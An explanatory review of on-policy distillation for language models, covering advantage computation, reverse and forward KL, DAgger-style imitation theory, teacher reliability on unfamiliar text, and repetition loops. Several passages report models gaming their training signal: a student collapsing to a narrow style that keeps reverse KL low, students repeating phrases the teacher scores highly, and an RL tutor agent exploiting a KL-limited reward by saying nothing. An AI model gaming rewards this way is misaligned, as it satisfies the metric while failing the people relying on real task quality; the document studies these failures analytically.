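# Whether a teacher model's next-token probabilities are a valid training signal on text far from its own training data

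## How a teacher model grades text written by its student

On-policy distillation (OPD) trains one language model, the student, using another, the teacher. The student writes answers to prompts, and the teacher assigns a probability to every token in those answers. Training then raises the student's probability for a token if the teacher's is higher, and lowers it if the teacher's is lower. Eight reports on recent models describe a stage of OPD: *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) from Alibaba, *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) from Xiaomi, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Upstage, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) from DeepSeek, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) from NVIDIA. NVIDIA used OPD only for the Super model in the last report.

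The method assumes that the teacher's probabilities still carry useful information when the student has written text the teacher never would, such as the same phrase repeated several hundred times. This assumption is hard to evaluate, partly because "useful" can mean several things.

### Next-token probabilities and distillation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (more than 100,000 of them in a large current model). It draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats. The model can compute these probabilities at every position of any text, including text it didn't write and text unlike anything in its training data. OPD depends on this property because the teacher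 has to grade text its student wrote. The same property raises the doubt about OPD, since the teacher returns probabilities even for unfamiliar text, where they may not be a valid training signal.

In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) trace distillation to 2015 work in which a student network learned to match a teacher's whole probability distribution instead of a single correct label. The distribution holds more information than the label because it also shows how much probability the teacher gives each wrong answer. For language models, the simplest version is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the teacher's text, in which the student learns to predict each next token in answers the teacher wrote.

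During this training the student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it makes an arithmetic mistake in the third line of a solution, it has to continue from a prefix that no teacher answer contained. It was never trained to continue from such a prefix, so it may well make another mistake and produce text even less like the teacher's. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that Kevin Lu and the company published in October 2025, compares it to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays superb moves but in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

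Several older methods address exposure bias. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, lists scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into the training prefixes, and DAgger, an algorithm from robotics and game playing that asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner encounters. Reinforcement learning (RL) also avoids exposure bias, because the student practices on its own attempts, but it usually gives one grade for a whole answer. A student that learns its answer of 21 was wrong does not learn which line contains the mistake. OPD also uses the student's own prefixes, but it grades every token.

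### One step of training

The student first writes rollouts, which are complete answers to a batch of prompts. Thinking Machines Lab's experiments use 64 prompts with four rollouts each by default. The software records the probability the student gave to each token it sampled.

Next the teacher processes each rollout. It writes nothing. A single pass over the finished text yields its probability for every token at once, which is far cheaper than generating text of the same length, and the slow work of writing falls to the smaller model. Subtracting one logarithm from the other gives the advantage of each token:

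$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi(y_t \mid c_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $c_t$ is the prefix before it, $q$ is the teacher and $\pi$ is the student. If the student assigned a probability of 0.5 to a token and the teacher assigns it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3. If the student assigned 0.2 and the teacher assigns 0.6, the advantage is about +1.1.

The last step is an ordinary RL update that uses the advantage in place of the reward. It makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely at that prefix and those with a negative advantage less likely. The company describes the whole method as a one-line change to RL code that already penalizes drift from a reference model. The updated student then writes new rollouts.

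The advantage measures how much the teacher and student disagree about a token. Where both models give a token probability 0.99, the advantage is zero, however good or bad the text is. A negative advantage makes the sampled token less likely but doesn't indicate which token should replace it. As Song and Zheng explain, the update raises the scores of all the other tokens in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so it barely raises a token that the teacher prefers but the student considers very unlikely. This matters because most sampled tokens can have negative advantages, as Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* at the start of training in math experiments with a 7-billion-parameter student.

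The update just described is token-level training, which credits each token only with its own advantage. Sequence-level training adds the advantages of all later tokens, so the credit also reflects how a token affects the text that follows. If the aim is to bring the student's distribution over whole texts close to the teacher's, the sequence-level version is mathematically correct, and Fu and colleagues show that the token-level version is biased. They also show that people use the token-level version anyway because the worst-case bound on the update's variance, or noise, grows with the square of the rollout's length, compared with the fourth power in sequence-level training. Thinking Machines Lab tried giving weight to later tokens, saw no improvement, and left them out.

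### Reverse and forward KL

The advantage has a close relation to a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It comes in two directions. Summing over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, reverse KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, q) = \sum_v \pi(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{\pi(v \mid c_t)}{q(v \mid c_t)}$$

and forward KL swaps the two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_v q(v \mid c_t)\,\log\frac{q(v \mid c_t)}{\pi(v \mid c_t)}$$

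Forward and reverse KL divergence are both zero when the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities match exactly, and positive otherwise. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, while forward KL weights it by the teacher's. A token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability for it minus the student's. Averaged over the tokens the student might sample at a given prefix, the advantage equals the negative of the reverse KL, so raising that average toward zero reduces reverse KL.

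*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) illustrates the weighting with a small example of three options. The student gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50, and the teacher gives them 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. The middle option contributes 0.99 to the reverse KL, whose total is 0.77 because the other two terms are slightly negative. In the forward KL, the middle option contributes little, and the largest term, 0.54, comes from the first option, which the student underweights. Reverse KL therefore mostly penalizes the student for putting probability on options that are unlikely under the teacher, while forward KL penalizes it for putting too little on options that are likely under the teacher.

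When a student is too small to copy its teacher exactly, the choice between forward and reverse KL affects what it learns. If the teacher has two distinct ways of solving a problem, a student trained with forward KL tends to spread its probability over both and whatever lies between them, while a student trained with reverse KL tends to settle on one, a property called mode seeking.

### Three ways of computing the loss

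The implementation that needs the least compute uses only the token the student sampled, as in the step above. This sampled-token loss is correct on average but noisy. Full-vocabulary OPD computes the whole sum at every position, which requires the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary and a great deal of memory. Top-K OPD falls between the two. It keeps the K most probable tokens, rescales both models' probabilities to sum to one over that set, and computes the divergence there. Some versions select the K tokens by the student's probabilities and others by the teacher's.

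Papers disagree about how much the choice matters. *DeepSeek-V4*, whose developers merged more than ten specialist teachers into one model, attributes high variance and frequent instability to the sampled-token loss and uses the full vocabulary instead. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compared the two on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that served as its own teacher, with extra information in the teacher's prompt. The full vocabulary scored 84.1 to the sampled-token loss's 82.1 on one measure and 60.0 to 57.3 on another. By contrast, *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the sampled-token loss did about as well as top-K with K of 4, 16 or 64, and that only K = 1 was clearly worse. *MOPD* (2026), a paper on distilling several teachers at once, also reports comparable results for the sampled and top-K forms. *KL for a KL* (2026)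 matched the full-vocabulary results with less computation in models of up to 14 billion parameters. It did so by subtracting a baseline from each sampled advantage, which reduces the noise without changing the average.

Sampled tokens may have a more basic limit than noise. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that when the teacher scores only the tokens the student chose, the tokens to which the teacher gives high probability can go unobserved. Text written by the teacher avoids this problem because each token is evidence of where the teacher places high probability.

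All three losses use the same teacher distribution at the same student-written prefix, so the choice between them matters less than it may seem for text far from the teacher's training data. Computing the full sum measures that distribution more accurately and can reveal alternatives that a single token doesn't show, but it cannot correct the distribution if the prefix has made it meaningless.

### The results in its favor

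The best-known evidence that the signal works comes from *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which compares two ways of further training an 8-billion-parameter model on math and code prompts. The model had already learned from teacher-written answers. AIME, in the table, is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. Scores are averages over repeated attempts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | GPU hours |
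|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | – |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation (OPD) scored higher than RL on both years of AIME with about a tenth of the compute. It also raised the share of AIME'24 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries from 90.0% to 93.3%, while RL left that share unchanged. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teachers, which were larger Qwen3 models that had been through RL themselves.

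Thinking Machines Lab tried to replicate this. The team first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts, after which it scored 60% on AIME'24. About 150 steps of OPD, using about 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. The team extrapolated that reaching 70% with more supervised training would have taken about two million prompts, and estimated that OPD reduced computation by a factor of 9 to 30, depending on what one counts. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the model it had started from. Distillation recovered the gain in fewer than ten steps, and reverse KL fell almost to zero.

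These results are strong, but in both cases the student had first trained on a large body of text from the teacher or a close relative, which affects how far the results generalize. Thinking Machines Lab says the purpose of this preparation is to make the student's tokens more likely to fall within the teacher's distribution. It is less clear how close it brought the student to the teacher, because QwQ-32B wrote the 400,000 answers, while the teacher in the OPD stage was Qwen3-8B. The lab had planned to use the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the teacher but found the 8B model slightly better. The lab also acknowledges that the prepared student in this experiment still did not fully cover the teacher's behavior, so training needed larger batches.

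Li and colleagues measured the effect of preparation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 answers from its teacher before starting OPD, and compared it with the same model without that stage. The prepared student began with a much larger overlap between its most probable tokens and the teacher's, trained smoothly, and finished higher. The unprepared one went through a period of marked instability. Some of the difference must come simply from 200,000 extra training examples, so the experiment does not isolate closeness as the cause, but it fits with what other developers do. *MOPD* calls teachers of the same origin as the student critical for stable training, and the teachers of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* branched off from the very checkpoint that became the student. (Even there, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.)

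So the successes show that a teacher's probabilities are a useful training signal on text that resembles the teacher's own, but they provide much less evidence about other text.

### The claim that reverse KL is "unhackable"

A familiar failure in RL is reward hacking, where a model finds outputs that score well on the reward but are bad by any sensible standard, such as long, confident answers that an automated grader rates highly. Thinking Machines Lab argues that on-policy distillation (OPD) differs from most reward models because reverse KL is "unhackable", in the sense that low KL "always corresponds to a high ...". Desirable here means desirable "from the teacher model's point of view".

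If the KL divergence summed over whole rollouts is low, it follows mathematically that the student's texts are ones the teacher would be likely to write. But a low divergence at one position means only that the two models agree on the next token given the preceding text. It doesn't show whether the teacher would be likely to write that preceding text, which in on-policy distillation comes from the student. Whether the teacher's probabilities are still useful after the student has repeated one phrase three hundred times is an empirical question that the definition of KL divergence can't settle.

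*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports something that looks like hacking. It varied the training loss between forward and reverse KL. At the reverse end, the student's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, surged and then dropped abruptly to near zero, and at the same moment most of its tokens began to show positive advantages. The paper calls this a "reward-hacking phenomenon" and infers from its training curves that the student had found a narrow way of writing that kept reverse KL low without acquiring the teacher's reasoning. If that is right, it need not contradict the claim as Thinking Machines qualified it. The problem is that a signal can satisfy that claim while the student gets worse. Training runs that collapse into repetition are a more extreme case of the same problem.

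### What "valid" can mean

Calling a teacher's probabilities a valid signal on some text can mean that they match what the teacher would actually do next, that they track the quality of the text as a whole, or that training on them improves the student. Having the teacher continue a student's text tests the first claim, comparing scores between good and bad rollouts tests the second, and only a training run can test the third.

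The teacher's probability for a single token is, by definition, how likely the teacher is to write that token next. But high probabilities on every token do not guarantee that the teacher would keep writing the same text for long. If a teacher gives each next token of a loop probability 0.99, it will still leave the loop within a hundred tokens about 63% of the time.

A teacher's probabilities can accurately reflect its predictions and still be a poor measure of quality. Thinking Machines Lab shows a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem itself, gives low probability to the tokens that begin the misleading lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it was predictable from what the student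 had already written. The grading arguably works here, because the penalty falls where the reasoning went wrong. It would not work if the penalized stretch were short and thousands of predictable tokens followed.

Fu and colleagues identify a hidden assumption of sampled-token OPD, which is that the teacher's scores are linked to quality. Li and colleagues tested this link on a 1.5-billion-parameter student by averaging the advantages over each rollout and measuring how well the average separated correct answers from incorrect ones. A correct rollout outscored an incorrect one 73% of the time with one teacher and 75% with another, moderately better than the 50% expected by chance. Training with the first teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, but training with the second produced no improvement, even though it was the slightly stronger model. Li and colleagues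 suspect that the second teacher's token-by-token corrections conflicted and canceled out, but they have not verified this.

When the same team distilled a student that RL had improved from a 7-billion-parameter model with slightly higher benchmark scores, the student fell back to roughly its level before RL. It had faithfully learned the teacher's way of reasoning, which suited a model of its size less well than its previous one.

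A training step can make the student worse even when the teacher is better than the student and its report is perfectly accurate. Suppose the options in the three-option example above are worth 1, ½ and 0. The teacher's average is then 0.325 and the student's is 0.275. A step of reverse-KL training raises the probability of the third option, because the teacher gives it an even higher probability than the student does. Most of that increase comes from the second option, so the student's average falls. If training continued until the two models matched, the student's average would rise to 0.325, but a run that stops early or drifts elsewhere might not recover the loss.

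Whether the teacher can solve the problems it is grading also seems to matter little. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) compared teachers that had received additional RL with teachers trained by the same recipe as the student, in two model families. Distillation from the RL-trained teachers worked even on sets of problems that the teacher could not solve at all, while distillation from the same-recipe teachers failed even on problems they solved every time.

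## What imitation learning theory requires of the teacher

Much of the theoretical case for OPD comes from imitation learning, which trains robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert. Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger, an algorithm from that field, as an inspiration for its method. DAgger's guarantee that errors will not compound depends on an expert that gives good advice in every situation the learner reaches. A teacher model learned from a limited body of text, so it may not meet this condition.

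### How DAgger keeps errors from compounding

Suppose a learner has to take $T$ actions in a row, each with a loss between 0 and 1. It trains on recordings of an expert until it chooses wrongly with only a small probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the learner's total loss can still exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. The learner has a probability of about $T\epsilon$ of making at least one mistake, and the first mistake can put it in unfamiliar situations where it errs at up to $T$ further steps.

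In an example they cite, a program predicts a sequence of symbols, each from the one before, so a mistake can make every later prediction wrong until another mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a sequence of 100 predictions contains about 4.7 wrong ones on average, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't carry over.

In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert marks what it would have done at each point, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far before acting again. If the learner ends up disagreeing with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that it creates itself, then

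$$J(\pi) \le J(q) + uT\epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the learner and $q$ is the expert. The constant $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof starts with the expert acting at all $T$ steps and hands them to the learner one by one. Each handover changes a single action, which differs from the expert's with average probability $\epsilon$ and then costs at most $u$.

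Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, recording more laps of human driving didn't help, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off the track. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a program trained only on an expert's play often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from a distance and its recordings contained no example of getting unstuck. DAgger collected labels for those situations, and the program learned to escape them. Similarly, the hope for OPD is that when a student gets stuck repeating a phrase, the teacher's probabilities will favor tokens that end the repetition.

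### Mistakes the expert can't undo

The size of $u$ determines whether the guarantee is worth anything. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call it the recoverability parameter. In terms of cost, it is

$$u = \max_{c,\,a}\,\big[\,Q(c,a) - Q(c,q)\,\big]$$

where $Q(c,a)$ is the expected cost of taking action $a$ in situation $c$ and leaving the rest to the expert, and $Q(c,q)$ is the cost if the expert chooses that action too. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the excess cost grows in proportion to $T$. If a single mistake ruins every later step, $u$ can be as large as $T$. The bound is then $T^2\epsilon$ again, no better than the one for training on recordings.

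A math answer usually gets one score at the end, so $u$ is at most 1. But $T$ is large. For a 10,000-token answer and a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the bound on the lost score is $10u$, which is informative only if $u$ is below 0.1. Some student mistakes lower the expected score by far more than 0.1. If the student writes a false equation that must be retracted to reach the right answer, a teacher that would have solved the problem 80% of the time may almost never solve it from that point.

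*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes this measurable. It defines the teacher's recoverability at a prefix as the fraction of the teacher's continuations from that prefix that reach a correct answer, so $u$ is the largest drop in that fraction that one token can cause. The paper says OPD assumes that the teacher can reach a correct answer from any prefix the student writes, and finds that this assumption often fails on incorrect rollouts.

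The guarantee is much easier to satisfy if the only goal is to agree with the expert. Ross and colleagues note that when the cost simply counts disagreements, $u$ is at most 1 per mistake in any situation. A student could therefore closely match its teacher on text from which neither can produce a good answer.

Foster and colleagues also question how much a learner gains in principle from the expert's labels on its own behavior. They show that if the expert is deterministic and the learner can represent it exactly, training on recordings with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, can already achieve error that grows only linearly in $T$. No interactive method can improve on this without further assumptions about the learner. The result doesn't show that OPD is unnecessary, because a small student usually can't represent a large teacher exactly and language models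 choose tokens at random. But it does weaken the argument for OPD based on the contrast between $T^2$ and $T$.

More recent proofs about distillation place similar conditions on the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* bounds how far a student's reward can fall short of its teacher's, but the bound depends on the teacher's recoverability and requires that a measure of overlap between the two models' texts be finite. *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, assumes that the teacher is reliable in the regions the student visits. It argues that a capable, well-calibrated teacher should rarely be uncertain there.

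*Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory of OPD as relatively limited. It cites one result showing that when an expert's actions contain errors, learning from recordings can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with $T$, while an on-policy method needs far less if the learner knows how the errors arise. Developers who use OPD don't know this about their teachers.

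### A learned teacher is accurate only on average

The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program with full access to the state of the game. It could simulate the consequences of every move, so it could work out what to do beside an obstacle as easily as on open ground. A language model has no such procedure. Its training makes its probabilities accurate on average over a particular body of text, which is little evidence that they are accurate on text that was rare or absent there.

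A short derivation shows how little. Let $e(c)$ be the teacher's error at prefix $c$, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an ideal teacher. Let $d(c)$ be the frequency of that prefix in the teacher's training text and $s(c)$ its frequency in the student's rollouts. If $d(c)$ is above zero wherever $s(c)$ is, the average error on student text is

$$\sum_c s(c)\,e(c) = \sum_c d(c)\,\frac{s(c)}{d(c)}\,e(c) \;\le\; C\,\epsilon_q, \qquad C = \max_c \frac{s(c)}{d(c)}$$

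where $\epsilon_q$ is the teacher's average error on its training text. The error on student text is at most the training error times the largest density ratio.

If no prefix is more than twice as common in the student's rollouts as in the teacher's training text, the teacher's error on the rollouts is at most twice its training error. But if one kind of prefix makes up 1% of the student's text and one billionth of the teacher's training text, the ratio is ten million. Even with a training error of 0.001, the bound is then 10,000, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. If the student writes prefixes that have zero density in the training distribution, there is no finite bound.

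Large ratios arise easily in long texts because the ratio for a prefix is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a student is 1% more likely than the training source to write each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole prefix is about 21,000.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, use the same ratio to classify imitation problems. They bound the excess cost for a learner trained on recordings by the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. They conclude that the learner has to query the expert again when the ratio is infinite and the learner can't represent the expert exactly. OPD does this for the student by querying the teacher, but the teacher's training has no equivalent step because the people who wrote its training text can't be queried.

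The teacher may still be right when the bound is useless. Neural networks often generalize to inputs they have never seen, and almost every long text is literally new. The derivation shows only that low training error can't establish that the teacher is reliable on unusual student text, so experiments have to test its reliability there.

Di and colleagues show that the damage from a bad teacher also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. When a student learns from several teachers at once, forward KL leads it to average their probabilities, while reverse KL leads it to take their geometric mean and rescale. Suppose one teacher gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.9 and an equally weighted second teacher gives it 0.0001. The student then gives the right answer a probability of 45% under forward KL and about 3% under reverse KL. A single confident error can therefore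 do much more harm under reverse KL, which is the usual choice in OPD.

### A teacher that is reliable only near its own path

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, built a simple example in which a teacher's reliability depends on where the student is. A point moves across a plane for up to 50 steps. The team used RL to train one small network, the teacher, to steer the point to a target, and separately trained another, the student, to steer it to a different target. They then distilled the teacher into the student. The angle between the targets, from 30 to 90 degrees, determined how far the student initially strayed from the teacher's usual path.

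At 30 and 45 degrees, both token-level and sequence-level training brought the student to the teacher's target. At 60, 75 and 90 degrees, token-level training still worked, but sequence-level training did worse because poor feedback from late in the path, which was unfamiliar to the teacher, also affected the updates to the first steps.

Zhang and colleagues describe this with a noise model. They assume that the advantage at step $k$ contains independent random noise with standard deviation $\delta k$. The mean squared error in the credit for the first step is then

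$$\delta^2\sum_{k=1}^{T}k^2 = \delta^2\,\frac{T(T+1)(2T+1)}{6}$$

which grows with the cube of the length. For 50 steps it is about 43,000$\delta^2$, compared with $\delta^2$ if the first step receives only its own advantage. The model explains why late errors could be so harmful, but the growth of the noise is an assumption, not a measurement.

As a control, the team replaced the learned teacher with a formula for the optimal policy. Sequence-level training then succeeded even when the student started out very different from the teacher, although it was slightly slower than token-level training. So the failure required both a large gap between student and teacher and a teacher whose training signal was poor far from its own trajectories, a case that DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover.

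Token-level training succeeds in the model of a point moving on a plane, but it is less clear what this implies for language models. It probably succeeds because the teacher's guidance is good in the early steps, and once those steps turn the point toward the teacher's target, the rest of the path enters regions familiar to the teacher. The point can also change direction at any time, whereas a false equation written by a language model stays in the prefix. The noise in this model has no preferred direction, so it averages out over many rollouts, but a teacher that made the same mistake every time would be a more serious problem.

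### Simple behavior that a predictor can't rule out

Spencer and colleagues describe one such systematic mistake in self-driving cars, which they call latching. In recordings of human drivers, a car that is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next. A program trained on these recordings learns to predict each action from the previous one, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

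*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect mistakes of this kind. It examines a common safeguard in RL, which penalizes a model for its KL divergence from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty is meant to stop the trained model from doing things people would never do, because the base model should give those things very low probability.

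Their argument against relying on this has four steps:

1. In a situation without precedent, a careful predictor has to give some probability to actions the people it imitates would never take, because it doesn't know enough to exclude them.
2. RL can find and amplify those actions.
3. Behavior that earns nearly the maximum reward tends to be simple, in the sense that a short program can specify it.
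4. A predictor that favors simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior.

Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. Any hypothesis about how people behave can be extended with a clause that makes them switch to some simple policy after a particular event. If the clause takes 20 bits, the new hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of data from before then can reduce that ratio. After the event, a model can follow the simple policy indefinitely while its total KL divergence from the predictor stays at about 14 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Each action that fits the policy is evidence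 for the new hypothesis, so the predictor assigns increasing probability to similar actions. More training data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex, which happens extremely slowly.

The direction of the KL divergence contributes to the problem. Training a predictor on human text reduces the forward KL from people to the predictor, which barely penalizes the predictor for putting a little probability on things people never do. Putting 1% on such an action raises the KL by only about 0.01 nats. A model that matches this predictor exactly will take the action 1% of the time, so its reverse KL to people is infinite even though its divergence from the predictor is zero.

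To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues used RL to train an agent that wrote a tutor's lines in a conversation, while the Mixtral-8x7B base model wrote the pupil's. The agent earned more reward when a classifier rated the pupil's replies as more positive. Its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens.

With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The pupil then said nothing either, and the classifier scored that silence as neutral, so the agent reliably received a reward of 0.5 per reply. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few exchanges, after which Mixtral gave high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. When conversations were longer but the total limit was unchanged, the share of empty lines stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat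 agents. Cohen and colleagues note that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and they doubt that the tutor keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations of this kind.

The experiment supports the steps about the predictor and about RL exploiting it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't confirm that high-reward behavior tends to be simple, since silence is simple regardless of the reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the evidence comes from one model and one artificial task.

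LessWrong commenters on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* mostly discussed the safeguard rather than the claim about predictors. One objected that tying a model to human behavior works only until someone wants it to do what humans can't. Another replied that extrapolating normal behavior to new situations may be no harder than extrapolating reward. A suggestion more relevant to OPD was to check whether text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A phrase repeated three hundred times might look normal at most tokens but abnormal in the summary.

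### From a penalty to a teacher

The argument applies only partly to OPD. Cohen and colleagues consider a model that pursues some other reward while a penalty constrains it. Plain OPD has no other reward, so nothing rewards the student for silence or repetition. If the student matched the teacher's distribution over whole rollouts, it would produce such text only as often as the teacher does. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that OPD will push a student into worthless text.

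But the claims about the predictor don't depend on who wrote the text or why, so they should also apply when a student falls into a simple pattern by accident. The teacher would likely give low probability to the first few tokens of the pattern and high probability to the rest. The correction would then be strong where the pattern begins and weak afterward, which makes it easy to miss in an average. A one-time divergence of 20 nats averages 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens but 0.002 over 10,000, so the average can improve as the worthless text gets longer. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to look at the total divergence for this reason.

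Most teachers in OPD were also not trained only to predict human text. Many have been through RL, which may have penalized them for rambling or never finishing. This could make a teacher better than its base model at breaking out of a simple pattern, although the patterns it encountered in RL came from its own outputs, not the student's.

Cohen and colleagues propose a predictor that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis, and uses the leftover probability as its chance of asking for help. With high probability, a model close to this predictor is at least as close to the people it imitates. The equivalent in OPD would be a teacher that gives no training signal on unfamiliar text. Nobody has found a practical way to build such a predictor, so the student's training loss treats an ordinary teacher's probabilities the same whether or not the teacher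 has any basis for them.

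## What the training loss does inside a repetition loop

Whether on-policy distillation (OPD) rewards a repetition loop depends on which tokens one averages over and on how the loss combines them. The average advantage at any prefix is the negative of the reverse KL, so it can never be positive. Still, a common explanation for students that end up repeating themselves is that OPD rewards repetition. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an early paper on the method, reported that small students sometimes wrote repeated phrases that scored highly with the teacher, and described this as reward hacking. *Demystifying OPD* (Luo, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of students whose rollouts suddenly grow until they hit the length limit.

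### A loop in numbers

At a prefix in ordinary text, let the student choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and let the teacher give them 0.8 and 0.2. The average advantage is

$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx -0.105$$

Deep inside a loop, let the student give probability 0.99 to the token that continues the loop and 0.01 to a token that leaves it. The teacher gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The repeated token then has an advantage of about +0.009 and the exit about −2.3, so the average is

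$$0.99 \times 0.009 + 0.01 \times (-2.3) \approx -0.014$$

Text in the loop scores closer to zero than ordinary text because the teacher and student assign nearly the same probabilities there. Its average advantage is still not positive, because the student leaves the loop about once every 100 tokens and the penalty for one exit cancels the gain from about 254 repeats.

The average is positive if it includes only tokens that stayed in the loop, since each of them scored +0.009. This can easily happen by accident, because a stretch of 100 loop tokens has a 37% chance of containing no exit, and a category such as "repeated tokens" excludes exits by definition. Luo and colleagues' report of larger advantages for repeated tokens than for others is therefore compatible with a negative average over everything the student might have written.

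Sampling settings can have the same effect. Top-p sampling restricts the student to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9. With that threshold, the student in this example would never sample the exit, and if the advantage still used the unrestricted probability of 0.99, it would be +0.009 for every loop token. This danger may be small in practice, since the AIME'24 score rose from 20.4 to 21.6 when Fu and colleagues added top-p sampling to sampled-token OPD.

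The sign of the average also doesn't determine what the student learns, because an update shifts probability between tokens at the same prefix. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, write the expected change in a token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) as

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta_b] = \eta\,\pi(b)\,\big(A_b - \bar{A}\big)$$

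where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(b)$ the student's probability for token $b$, $A_b$ its advantage and $\bar{A}$ the average advantage at that prefix. The repeated token is above the average and the exit is below it, so training moves the student from 0.99 toward the teacher's 0.999. At 0.99 a loop lasts about 100 tokens on average, and at 0.999 about 1,000. By learning exactly what the teacher reports, the student makes its loops ten times as long.

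If the teacher gave the repeated token a probability of only 0.95, the same loss would shorten the average loop to 20 tokens. Whether the loss lengthens or shortens loops therefore depends on whether the teacher gives the repetition a higher probability of continuing than the student does. Language models generally give a high probability to repeated text continuing.

*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a condition under which closer agreement with the teacher makes a student worse. In a small step that changes each token's probability in proportion to $\pi(b)(A_b-\bar{A})$, the reverse KL at that prefix falls at a rate equal to the variance of the advantage. The expected task reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the advantage and the reward that follows each token. If leaving the loop is more likely to lead to a correct answer than repeating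 again, the more valuable token has the lower advantage, so the covariance is negative and the expected reward falls along with the KL.

### How far one update moves a token

The size of the update depends strongly on how certain the student already is. For a sampled token with student probability $p$ and advantage $A$, Zhang, Liao and colleagues show that a small step changes the probability by

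$$|\Delta p| \approx \eta\,|A|\,p\,\Big[(1-p)^2 + \sum_{b \ne u}\pi(b)^2\Big]$$

where $u$ is the sampled token. The sum over the other tokens lies between zero and $(1-p)^2$, so the change is between one and two times $\eta|A|p(1-p)^2$. It reaches the upper limit when there are only two options.

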